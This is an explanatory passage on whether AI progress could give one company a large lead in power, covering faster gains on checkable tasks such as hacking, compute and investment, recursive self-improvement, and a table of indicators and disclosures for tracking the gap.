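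A short burst of AI progress could still matter in a conflict. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as programming. Hacking may be one of these tasks, since an attacker can usually tell whether it has gained access. A company could then gain a large lead in cyberattacks while staying level with its rivals in robotics or managing people.

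As the table of lead times shows, acceleration would widen the gap in ability even if followers stayed the same number of months behind. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power. But if followers quickly got the same tools, they might trail by fewer months, and the gap in ability might not grow.

Money could also widen a lead. A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips to build its next system. But investors have so far paid for much of AI companies' spending, so a trailing company with rich backers can keep up even if it earns less.

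Past leads are an uncertain guide to future ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI advances feed back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, improvements can start to build on each other before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast without improvements building on each other. The short leads of 2024–2026 therefore don't rule out much longer ones later.

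### How to tell which way things are going

Better measurements could show whether AI systems are becoming more equal in power or less. The most useful ones would cover hardware and secret models as well as test scores.

| What to measure | Sign of nearly equal power | Sign of a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| How long one company stays ahead, counting unreleased models | Weeks or a few months | A year or more, with a growing difference in ability |
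| How long rivals take to match a new ability | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Extra research effort from each ECI point | Well below 15%, or similar at all leading companies | Above 15% at one company only |
| Computing power available to run AI systems | Several owners have similar amounts | One owner has most of it |
| Contests between different models on realistic networks | Either side can win | The same side wins quickly, even with fewer computers |

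No single measure would show how unequal in power advanced AI systems are likely to be. GPT-4 led for almost a year, but its competitors still caught up. One company could also own most of the hardware but use it to serve millions of customers, which would leave less for a conflict unless the company cut them off.

Outsiders can already track the measure in the second row through open-weight models, at least for abilities that the leaders have made public. The other rows require information that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Without these figures, a growing gap could go unnoticed. If the leading company stopped releasing its best models, its rivals would seem to catch up in the public rankings even as they fell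 further behind.
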